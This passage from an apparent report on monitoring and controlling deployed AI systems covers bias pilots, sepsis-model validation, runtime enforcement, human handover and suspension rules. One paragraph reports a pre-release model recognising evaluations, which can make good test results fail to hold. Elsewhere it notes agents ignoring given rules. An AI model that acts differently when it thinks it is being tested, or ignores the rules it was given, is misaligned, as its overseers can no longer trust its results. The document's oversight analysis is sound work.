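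Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates this to autumn 2024, but the organisation's methodology and Pulitzer Center give November 2023.) The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### What the pilot showed and what may have caused it

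The pilot showed that a pass on older applications did not carry over to new ones. The size of the new bias is less clear, because a ratio such as 22% can rest on few people or many. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, and a model with no underlying difference would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 16% of the time. If the shares were 20% for men and 24.4% for women, that probability would be about 3%.

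Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. That is closer to "undecided" than to "violated". He wanted about 12 more months of testing, but each month would have exposed real applicants to the model's mistakes, so the city had a good reason to stop before it was certain.

The cause is harder to establish. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which would fit a model trained on data where most cases needed investigation. That could explain why the model flagged too many people, and raising the threshold might have fixed it. It does not explain why the model now made more mistakes about women and Dutch applicants. The reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the reweighted model still disadvantaged men on the older applications.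 The applicants may also have differed between the two tests, the staff who decided which flags were mistakes may have applied different standards, or the reversal may partly have been chance.

A comparison with caseworkers during the same months would have helped. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, leaving nothing to compare it with. The city had examined its caseworkers earlier and found that they, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The pilot's results resembled this pattern, but nobody has shown a connection. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to those caseworkers, so stopping the model did not remove bias from the screening.

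Outsiders can check these findings only in part. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. Checking the findings this way meant trusting the city, although Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report. The totals also covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood separately, so they cannot show how the model treated non-Dutch women, and de Zwart's warning remains untested.

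### One medical model in four health systems

Hospitals provide larger samples. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a US health software company, released the program's second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers examined 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found, for each system, the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

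| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

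A threshold set in one hospital may not work in another. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would get more false alarms if they used Michigan's threshold of 14. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients before using it, so a given score did not mean the same thing everywhere.

The model was best at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts was correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more common. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own error rates, about half of its alerts would be correct. The model would pass a test requiring at least 25% of alerts to be correct in Oregon but fail it at MetroHealth, mainly because sepsis was less common there.

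The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% in Michigan.

Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reaches a similar conclusion about several of Epic's models, which did worse in outside studies than in Epic's own, with results that varied widely. The second sepsis model is a partial exception, because at three of the four health systems it roughly matched or exceeded the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

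### The same system over time

A hospital that validates a model locally still has to repeat the validation. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems within one large healthcare organisation. None kept the performance it had shown in validation, even though nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during the study.

The clinical models' calibration usually deteriorated first. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Suppose a well-calibrated model starts to double every risk. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, and a monitor that tracks only AUROC would not detect the problem. But a rule that calls a doctor at a predicted risk of 20% would now do so for patients whose true risk is 10%.

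Kopanitsa found that the deterioration was more closely associated with changes in how staff recorded and delivered data than with changes in the patients. Missing inputs and late data gave warning well before outcomes were available. These are associations in four anonymous systems at a single organisation, so they do not prove that late data caused the decline. They do suggest adding a count of missing and late inputs to a monitor, which is easy to do and doesn't require waiting for labels.

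*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a change of this kind at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider. Clalit used a model with 48 inputs to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. One input was LDH, an enzyme measured in blood tests. LDH values were stable from the training period in January 2018 until a change of laboratory kit in March 2023, then drifted for 18 months. Clalit's monitoring of the model's inputs detected the shift. LDH had little influence on the predictions, so this is evidence that input monitoring can detect a real change, but not that it prevented harm to patients.

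Such changes can also affect some patients more than others, so *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends tracking performance within subgroups over time. This tracking has to rely on small samples and wait for patient outcomes.

### Values in real conversations

An organisation deploying a chatbot may not know in advance which settings matter. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values expressed in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, without choosing those values beforehand. From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, they kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. A language model then named the values in each response, where a value was any consideration about what is good or desirable that appeared to shape the response.

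The analysis found 3,307 different values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "transparency" in 17.4%, but most values were rare and many depended on the task. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when people asked for relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. "Transparency" varied least between tasks, but the standard deviation of its frequency across tasks was still 1.23 times the average.

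The values Claude expressed also depended on what the user wanted. Claude mostly supported the values users expressed. It strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations, typically when users asked for harmful or unethical content. In those conversations, it was more likely to state its own values explicitly. A bank that tested its assistant only with polite customers would see few of these responses.

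The study was exploratory and did not judge whether responses were acceptable. It did not specify how often a value should appear, and a value's absence may not be a fault, since an answer about tax forms need not mention healthy boundaries. A frequent label also doesn't show that responses were good, because a response can express concern for "patient wellbeing" and still give bad medical advice. The researchers found rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations, and passed possible jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) to Anthropic's safety teams. An organisation could use such findings to decide what to test, write a norm for that setting, and then test new conversations against it.

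Huang and colleagues used Claude models to do the labelling, and acknowledge that these models may be predisposed to find values such as helpfulness in other Claude models' answers. To protect privacy, the method also discards features that occur in only one or a few conversations, so it can miss a serious failure that happened once.

Runtime monitoring requires real users, so before release developers have to rely on staged tests, which models may recognise. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. Good results before release may therefore not hold once customers are using the model.

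## Automatic responses while the system runs

When a monitor reports or predicts a violation, software can respond within seconds, long before a manager reads the report. Suppose the bank's chat assistant has written a reply that promises a loan. The table lists the software's main options at that point.

| Response | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn staff or the customer | Someone who will read the warning | Their attention | The reply has already gone out, or people ignore frequent warnings |
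| Block the reply | A way to hold each reply until the monitor has checked it | A delay on every reply | The customer gets no answer |
| Ask the assistant to try again | A model whose answers vary | Another run for each attempt | Every attempt repeats the mistake |
| Restate the rule | A readable version of the rule at risk | A longer prompt and another run | The model ignores the reminder |
| Switch to a simpler or safer system | A second system that can take over midway | Maintaining and testing both systems | The second system has the same fault, or does the job badly |
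| Hand over to a person | Staff with time, information and authority | Wages and waiting | Nobody is free, or the person lacks the background |

The bank can combine these, for example by asking for a second attempt and calling a loan officer only if that fails too.

### Blocking, retrying and reminding

To block replies, the bank has to hold every one for checking, so customers can no longer watch the text appear as the model writes it. Blocking also works only for things the assistant must not do. If the assistant should delete a payslip but doesn't, there is no action to block, so the software has to delete the file itself or get the assistant to do it.

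Many monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide which score triggers a response. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a score from a separate model crosses a threshold. In tests on mathematical reasoning and on attempts to provoke unsafe output, it was competitive with more advanced monitors that use sequential tests.

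Choosing the threshold is the hard part. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* explains that the false alarm rate on a small validation set may, by chance, be lower than the rate on new data. Schirmer and colleagues use conformal risk control, which allows for this by counting one extra false alarm. Suppose the bank has 199 acceptable conversations and wants at most 5% of such conversations to trigger an alarm. It picks a threshold that at most nine of the 199 cross, since (9 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 5%. This keeps the false alarm rate within 5% on average, as long as new conversations resemble the old ones.

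Asking the assistant for another attempt helps if the fault is occasional. If it makes an improper promise in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, five attempts will all fail only 0.2% of the time. If it has misunderstood the bank's policy and fails 90% of the time, all five will fail 59% of the time.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, a system that checks a model's actions while the model is generating them. Agent-C translates rules about the order of actions into formal logic and uses a solver to check each action against them. If an action would break a rule, Agent-C backtracks and generates one that complies. The researchers evaluated it on retail customer service and airline ticket reservations. A compliant action may still not help the customer, so the operator would have to check that separately.

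Reminders are easy to add, but models often don't follow rules they have been given. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports an experiment in which models received the jurisdiction, the text of the law and worked examples of the breaches to avoid. Their average legal compliance rate rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached 70%, and models with openly available weights levelled off at 39%. The experiment tested instructions from whoever deploys the model. A reminder about one rule, given just before the model is likely to break it, might work better.

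### Predicting a violation

To give such a reminder in time, the software has to predict the violation. Alamdari and colleagues built a version of TRAC that does this before each action:

1. The agent's model generates several possible continuations of the task, each a few steps long.
2. TRAC checks every continuation against the rules.
3. For each rule, the share of continuations that break it becomes the estimated risk.
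4. If the risk reaches a threshold, the software intervenes.

With *m* continuations, the estimate is

risk ≈ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₘ) / *m*

where *v*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* contains a violation and 0 if it does not. The experiments looked three steps ahead.

Suppose a customer of the bank has just withdrawn consent to the use of her payslip, and the assistant must delete it by the next step. The software generates ten continuations, and the assistant fails to delete the payslip in four of them. The estimated risk is 40%, so the software intervenes if the threshold is 20%.

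Ten samples give a rough estimate of the risk. If the true risk is 10%, the software will still intervene about 26% of the time, and if the true risk is 30%, it will fail to intervene about 15% of the time. With 100 samples, each error happens less than 1% of the time, but the model has to generate 300 extra steps before every action.

More samples cannot correct the other sources of error. The continuations contain no new input, so in the bank's case the software would predict a conversation in which the customer says nothing more. Alamdari and colleagues also generated the continuations at a temperature of 0.8, while the agent used 0.2 for its real actions. A higher temperature makes a model's output more varied, so the estimate describes a somewhat more erratic agent than the one being monitored.

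A short horizon also limits what the software can prevent. The cooking agent may take a knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. When it reaches for the knife, a possible violation is still too far ahead for a three-step prediction. The software can predict the violation only after the agent has the knife. The agent can still comply then, but it could do so by chopping a carrot that the recipe doesn't need, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

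### What TRAC's interventions achieved

Alamdari and colleagues compared agents under three interventions with agents that ran without any. In the first, the model generated five possible outputs and the software chose the one with the fewest predicted violations. In the second, the software translated the remaining formula into ordinary language and added it to the prompt as a reminder, with an instruction to double-check compliance. In the third, a "safer" model chose the action. This was the same language model with a different prompt, which listed the rules and the agent's past actions but left out the task.

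The tasks were simpler than those in the comparison with judge models. In Trucks, the agent delivered five packages under 15 rules. In TextWorld, it found four or five ingredients, cooked a meal and ate it. In ScienceWorld, it mixed green paint under eight rules, one of which forbade it to pick up, pour or dip the yellow paint. All the agents, including those without intervention, received the rules at every step, so the reminder's only advantage was that it singled out the rule at risk.

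The paper gives violation rates and task performance only in charts, not as numbers in the text. Across 40 runs of each method, the interventions reduced violations in all three environments, by amounts that varied with the model and the environment. Every combination of model and environment also improved with at least one of the three interventions. This is weaker evidence than the reduction across all three environments, because even if the interventions had no effect, at least one would beat the baseline about 75% of the time by chance. An organisation would still have to find out which intervention works for its own system.

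The researchers measured task performance by reward, such as the number of packages delivered, and found no significant loss. With 40 runs, they could have missed a moderate one. If rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error for the difference between two methods would be about 0.13. They also chose models capable enough to follow the instructions but not so capable that violations were rare. With a stronger model, there are fewer violations to prevent, but every prediction still takes extra computing.

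### Rules with exceptions on a care robot

TRAC's interventions steer a model towards actions that comply, but an enforcer can also choose the action for the system. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, which does this for robots. A SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule has a default ("if this happens, do that") followed by exceptions that begin with "unless".

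Their example is a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and diet. One rule applies when the patient is not exercising during a training session. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions. The first applies if the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the second if the robot has already encouraged the patient, and the third if the exercises have caused a physical problem. Each exception also requires the conditions of all the earlier ones.

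| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Wait a minute, then show the next exercise |
| Yes | No | Either | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask on its screen how the patient wants to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Say that the session is suspended and alert a nurse |

Suppose a patient stops after six of ten repetitions, and the robot has planned to show the next exercise. The monitor turns the camera's count into the condition "too few repetitions". The enforcer runs the rules and returns the obligation to encourage the patient. A third component translates this into tasks the robot can perform, such as speaking a sentence, and the robot performs them instead of showing the next exercise. The rules are separate from the robot's software, so staff can replace them while the robot is running.

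The first row of the table mishandles a patient who finishes all ten repetitions and then has chest pain. The patient has not done too few, so under the rule the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues ordered the exceptions this way so that the robot would not interrupt a session whenever someone lacked motivation. They say that the robot's ordinary programming should handle severe physical problems. That is reasonable if that programming exists, but enforced tasks override planned ones, so someone has to check that the enforcer cannot cancel an emergency call.

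The researchers tested the enforcer on 750 randomly generated situations, having worked out which action the rules required in each. The enforcer chose that action every time. By the 3/*n* rule, its error rate in situations of this kind is probably below 0.4%. The instruction reached the robot after 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most.

The robot's rule set has only nine rules and 23 clauses (defaults and exceptions), so the researchers also tested 110 artificial sets, the largest with 60 rules of 20 clauses each. The time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. About half of the sets ran in under 300 milliseconds.

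These results show that the enforcer applies its rules correctly and quickly to the facts it receives. The researchers simulated those facts, so the tests do not show whether a robot can tell that a patient is in pain. They also used the rules as the standard of correctness, so showing the next exercise to the patient with chest pain would count as a success. A humanoid robot called ARI carried out the training rule in a demonstration, but that version did not yet implement time limits such as the one-minute wait.

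Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the rule set in interviews. They generally found it clear and correct, and their suggestions led to changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. No patients or nurses reviewed the rules, and they might have noticed other problems.

An exception can also cancel an obligation without replacing it. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis et al., 2026) describes a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its operator starts the camera. If someone is nearby, it must fly home instead, because a loud alarm would disturb them. But if the temperature is also above 35°C, which counts as evidence of fire under the rule, neither obligation applies. On a hot afternoon with no fire, the drone would therefore no longer have to leave when someone is nearby, and its operator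 might not know why.

### Handing over to a person

Some of the robot's rules pass a decision to someone else. If a patient cares about privacy, the robot closes the door before training. But if the room is too warm, it asks her for permission to keep the door open, because privacy and physical safety conflict and she can weigh them better than the robot. If she refuses, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse instead of starting the session.

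Handover works well in this case because the patient is present, understands the question and has time to answer. A loan officer who receives a single held reply from a long chat may have none of these advantages. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, argue that human approval creates bottlenecks and shifts checking to reviewers who may lack expertise in the field. They do not test this, but simple arithmetic shows how a bottleneck can develop.

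Suppose one loan officer receives an average of 12 held replies an hour and takes four minutes on average to review each. She is busy 80% of the time. If the replies arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 16 minutes. If the number of held replies rises by 15%, she is busy 92% of the time and the average wait is 46 minutes. Most customers would have left the chat by then. She might keep up by approving replies without reading them properly, but that would defeat the purpose of handing them to her.

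The organisation therefore has to decide what happens if nobody responds. Holding everything until someone is free is safe for a mortgage letter but not for a patient whose blood sugar is falling. Under one of its mealtime rules, the robot gently tries to wake a sleeping patient and alerts a nurse if the patient is still asleep after five minutes. Under a similar rule, the bank could message the customer after two minutes with a time for a phone call.

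The person also needs to know why they received the case. TRAC saves a witness as evidence, and the loan officer could see from it, without reading the whole chat, that the customer withdrew consent at step 2 and that the payslip is still in the system.

A system also has to detect when to hand over. Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of autonomy, one of which lets an agent act within set limits and escalate when its confidence falls below a threshold. They also describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers for names on a United Nations sanctions list. It ran in shadow mode, alongside the existing process but without making decisions. The agent missed two matches because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An agent may have high confidence when it finds no match, so a confidence threshold might not have caught these cases, but a separate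 monitor with its own list of names could have.

### When the response does harm

A false alarm that only creates a log entry wastes a reviewer's time, but one that triggers a response can hurt someone. Another of the robot's rules covers patients who ask for food outside mealtimes. If the patient's blood glucose is low, the robot must give her a snack and tell the nurse. Otherwise, it must explain why she can't eat. If the sensor wrongly reports a normal level, the enforcer will make the robot refuse food to a patient who urgently needs it.

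The judge in the earlier example raised 1,079 alarms in a month, of which 80 were correct. If the bank blocked every reply that triggered an alarm, it would stop 80 improper promises and 999 acceptable replies. Blocking does more good than harm only if an improper promise is at least 12.5 times as bad as a blocked reply. In general, if *q* is the chance that an alarm is correct, blocking is worthwhile when

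*q* × harm prevented > (1 − *q*) × harm caused by a false alarm

The bank might decide that a false promise of a mortgage meets this condition and a slightly cold greeting does not. It could then block replies that contain the false promise and only record the cold greetings. The trade-off is different for milder responses, since a second attempt at a reply may delay the customer by only a few seconds.

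Frequent correction can also keep the organisation from noticing that it ought to withdraw a system. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 replies a month and a filter blocks 95% of its improper promises. The bank allows at most 1% of the replies that customers receive to contain one.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Promises the assistant writes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Promises the filter blocks | 95 | 950 |
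| Promises that reach customers | 5 | 50 |
| Share of delivered replies | 0.05% | 0.55% |

The system passes in both months, but the assistant has become ten times worse, so the system now depends heavily on the filter. If the filter's detection rate fell to 80% in July, 200 promises would get through, more than twice the bank's limit. Alamdari and colleagues warn that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems, and a filter that works well makes that mistake easier to make.

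The bank can guard against this by testing the assistant's output before the filter as well as after it. It could set a separate limit for drafts, such as at most 2% containing an improper promise, and refer any breach to the person who decides whether the assistant stays in use. June's rate of 10% would breach this limit. The bank should also count how often the filter intervenes in each context. If the filter blocks 1% of acceptable replies in English and 4% in Welsh, Welsh speakers get a worse service, even if the replies that reach them are just as good.

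Testing whether an intervention works requires comparing cases with and without it. Suppose the software predicts 400 violations in a month and issues a reminder each time, and 20 of the replies still break the rule. These counts alone don't show how many violations the reminders prevented, because many of the other 380 replies might have been fine anyway. To find out, the bank could randomly leave out the reminder in another 100 cases where the software predicts a violation. If 30 of those replies break the rule, then about 120 of the 400 would have done so without reminders, and the reminders prevented about 100 violations. The other 280 or so reminders were unnecessary.

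The bank can avoid exposing customers to those 30 replies by generating each one without a reminder, having someone label it, and sending a corrected version instead. Longer interactions are harder to test this way because one changed reply can alter everything that follows, so the bank would need simulated customers. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model or the reminder's wording, since either could change how often the assistant complies.

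## Restricting, suspending and restoring a system

Filters, retries and reminders correct one output at a time. People should decide whether the system stays in use, because that decision requires weighing the value whose test the system failed against everything else the system does. They can also choose measures short of shutting it down.

### A ladder of decisions

The table shows how the bank could arrange these decisions before launch. The triggers are illustrative.

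| Decision | Trigger | Who may take it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Three confirmed violations of one test in a week | The test's owner | A written finding |
| Add human review | Confirmed violations concentrated in one group or task | The test's owner | The system passes the test for that group again |
| Narrow the use | Failure in one context, such as self-employed applicants | The test's owner | The system passes there while people make the real decisions |
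| Return to an earlier version | The failure began with an update | The engineer on duty | The corrected update passes every test |
| Suspend | Milder measures cannot contain the harm, or the monitor has been down for a day | Any of six named people | Staff have found the cause and tested the repair, and the chief risk officer signs |
| Withdraw | No repair works, or the same cause leads to a second suspension within a year | The board | Nothing; a replacement needs its own approval |

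Human review and narrower use are restrictions, since the system keeps working within new limits.

The head of retail lending owns the affordability test, but that department loses business whenever the system stops. The bank should therefore let people outside the department suspend the system too, and have one senior person decide whether to restart it. A needless stop usually causes a few days of slow service, while a premature restart exposes customers to the same fault again. This reasoning is weaker where stopping is dangerous, as when a hospital relies on a model to detect sepsis at night.

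Returning to an earlier version is often the quickest remedy, and OpenAI did this when it withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025. It works only if the earlier version can still run, so a bank that rents its model cannot go back to a version that the provider has shut down. Going back may also restore a security flaw that the update was meant to fix.

More severe measures should require stronger evidence. The bank could investigate when the betting sceptic's wealth reaches 20, add human review at 100 and consider suspension at 1,000. With approval rates of 70% for men and 50% for women, she typically reaches these levels after about 73, 112 and 168 pairs of applicants. If the approval rates were equal, her chances of ever reaching them would be at most 5%, 1% and 0.1%.

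Even a tiny gap would eventually take her past 1,000, so the trigger for suspension also needs a larger tolerance than the trigger for an investigation, such as 20 points instead of 10.

Missing monitoring data also needs to trigger a response. If the labelling function crashes, the monitor reports no violations and the dashboard looks better than usual. The table therefore lists a day without a working monitor as grounds for suspension.

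### Twenty wrongful refusals a day

Suppose a lender's system handles 5,000 applications a day, and one group makes up 20% of applicants. The system wrongly refuses 5% of that group and 3% of everyone else. The group has 20 more wrongful refusals a day than it would at the other applicants' rate. The lender allows a gap of at most one percentage point. Nobody knows the cause yet, and the engineers expect to need 20 working days.

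The lender considers three options. It could keep the system running until the repair and accept about 400 extra wrongful refusals in that group. It could have staff review the group's 300 daily refusals, which takes 15 minutes each and catches 60% of the wrongful ones. Or it could suspend the system and have staff decide every application. It has 100 people for this, who each spend six hours a day on applications and take half an hour for each one. They wrongly refuse 5% of the group and 4% of everyone else.

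| Per day | Continue | Review the group's refusals | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in the group | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| Wrongful refusals of other applicants | 120 | 120 | 38 |
| Staff hours | 0 | 75 | 600 |
| New applications left waiting | 0 | 0 | 3,800 |
| Other value affected | None | Privacy | Timely access to credit |

Keeping the system running leaves the other values as they were but sacrifices fairness. The lender can contact the 400 people later and reconsider their cases, but by then someone else may have bought the house one of them wanted.

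Reviewing the group's refusals reverses the gap. The group's rate falls to 2% while everyone else's stays at 3%, and the other applicants could reasonably ask why their refusals aren't reviewed too. The lender must also know each applicant's group on the day of the decision. A monitor can delete that information after counting it, but a program that sends cases to reviewers has to act on it, and in some countries treating applicants differently by sex or ethnicity may itself be unlawful. Reviewers will also approve some applicants they shouldn't. If they overturn 4% of the 250 correct refusals, ten people a day will get loans they cannot afford.

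Suspension results in the fewest wrongful refusals, but only because staff decide 1,200 applications a day instead of 5,000. Staff would wrongly refuse 210 people per 5,000 decisions, compared with the system's 170. Of the 3,800 new applicants who wait each day, 760 belong to the disadvantaged group. The lender would delay these 760 decisions to spare 38 people in the group a wrongful refusal, and some of the 760 will be wrongly refused later anyway.

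A fourth option, reviewing every refusal, makes better use of the same staff. It takes 375 hours a day if the system refuses 30% of all applicants. Reviewing them all cuts wrongful refusals to 20 in the group and 48 among the others and shrinks the gap to 0.8 points, and reviewers don't need to know who belongs to which group. Restoring an earlier version might cost even less because it needs no extra staff. If last quarter's model wrongly refused 3.5% of applicants in every group, going back to it would remove the gap but mean 175 wrongful refusals a day instead of 170. The lender would have to decide whether equal treatment justifies five more wrongful refusals a day.

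The comparison would have a different result if the harm could not be undone. If the system were choosing drug doses, 20 extra errors a day could justify stopping it within the hour. The Utah Office of AI Policy, which supervises AI trials in the state, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to allow a test when the harm from a wrong answer would be greater or harder to undo.

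### Substitutes and conditions for return

Suspending a system is practical only if something else can do its work. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines an early rule on this point, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. The directive requires government departments to monitor the outcomes of automated decisions on a schedule and to have contingency plans or backup systems in case a system becomes unavailable.

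Whatever replaces a suspended system can have the same fault, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did when they took over again from Smart Check. The lender should run its tests on staff decisions before staff have to take over, and keep enough trained people to make those decisions.

A suspended system produces no live results, so the lender has to collect evidence for restoring it another way, such as running the repaired system in shadow mode. If the repaired system would wrongly refuse 3% of applicants both inside and outside the group, the lender needs about 5,600 applicants from the group and four times as many others to estimate the gap to within half a percentage point. Staff decide 240 of the group's applications a day during the suspension, so this takes 23 working days, provided someone also checks which of the system's refusals would have been wrong. A live trial on 5% of applications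 would include only 50 of the group's members a day and take 112 days, and any mistakes would affect real applicants.

The repaired system should also be able to pass the tests it passed before, because fixing one problem can cause another. For example, engineers could close the fairness gap by giving the model more personal data, but this would breach the privacy norm. In Amsterdam, reweighting closed one gap while others grew.

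Medical regulators can settle such conditions in advance. *Beyond Component Testing* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices. Each plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them, so the FDA can review the plan once instead of reviewing every change.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

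Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

| Subject | Who acts | What the Act requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan |
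| Corrective action (Article 20) | Provider | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act |
| Suspension (Article 26) | Deployer | If normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, inform the provider and the authority, and suspend use |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Report within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
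| Powers over systems (Article 79) | National authority | Order correction, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days, and restrict or ban the system if the operator does not act |

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them through an amendment called the digital omnibus, partly because technical standards were late. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A system already on the market before the relevant date is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

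As of December 2026, the Act does not yet oblige a bank to suspend a credit system that treats a group unfairly. Laws against discrimination already apply, but they work mainly through complaints and courts. Even after 2027, a bank will meet its monitoring duty under the Act if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

National authorities have been able to investigate AI systems that present a risk since 2 August 2026, though systems have fewer rules to breach until the high-risk duties start. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, since the same date. It can evaluate a model, ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

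### Duties of US federal agencies

US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. Rao and colleagues cite it for its continuous monitoring requirements. It concerns "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, which require them to test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train its operators, keep human oversight and a fail-safe, offer people a way to appeal, and collect user feedback.

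An agency that has not adopted the practices for a high-impact system must stop using it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations.

The memorandum requires an agency to switch off a system when a required practice is missing, not when the system fails a test. An agency that monitors its benefits system and finds a gap of two percentage points has done the required monitoring. The agency is supposed to reduce the harm, but the memorandum sets no gap at which it must switch the system off.

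### What the rules leave open

The EU's AI Act and the US memorandum M-25-21 require organisations to monitor AI systems and sometimes to stop them, but neither supplies a value-based test. They do not specify which fairness measure to use, how large a gap is acceptable, how many decisions to examine, or what evidence should allow a suspended system to return. The AI Act takes its idea of risk from EU product law, under which risk depends on whether a possible harm exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose. Two lawyers could disagree about whether 20 extra wrongful refusals a day would be acceptable under that standard.

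This vagueness is reasonable because no single limit would suit both mortgages and sepsis alerts. But Shen and colleagues observe that monitoring is relatively easy to set up once someone has specified a metric, and that a requirement nobody can check will not protect people effectively. Binding duties alone do not solve this problem. EU law already requires manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale, yet *Beyond Component Testing* finds that the methods for demonstrating compliance remain fragmented.

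The organisation that runs the system therefore usually writes its own limits, and has an incentive to make them loose. A regulator can counter this by approving the limits before launch and publishing them, as Utah has partly done.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's pilots let AI systems take over part of a physician's work while oversight loosens in stages. The state's Office of AI Policy and the state's professional licensing division can jointly waive a state rule for one company, initially for 12 months. Doctronic's pilot began in October 2025 and covers renewals of nearly 200 common medicines. Legion Health's covers renewals of psychiatric medicines. In October 2026, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the newest pilot to start lets Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams.

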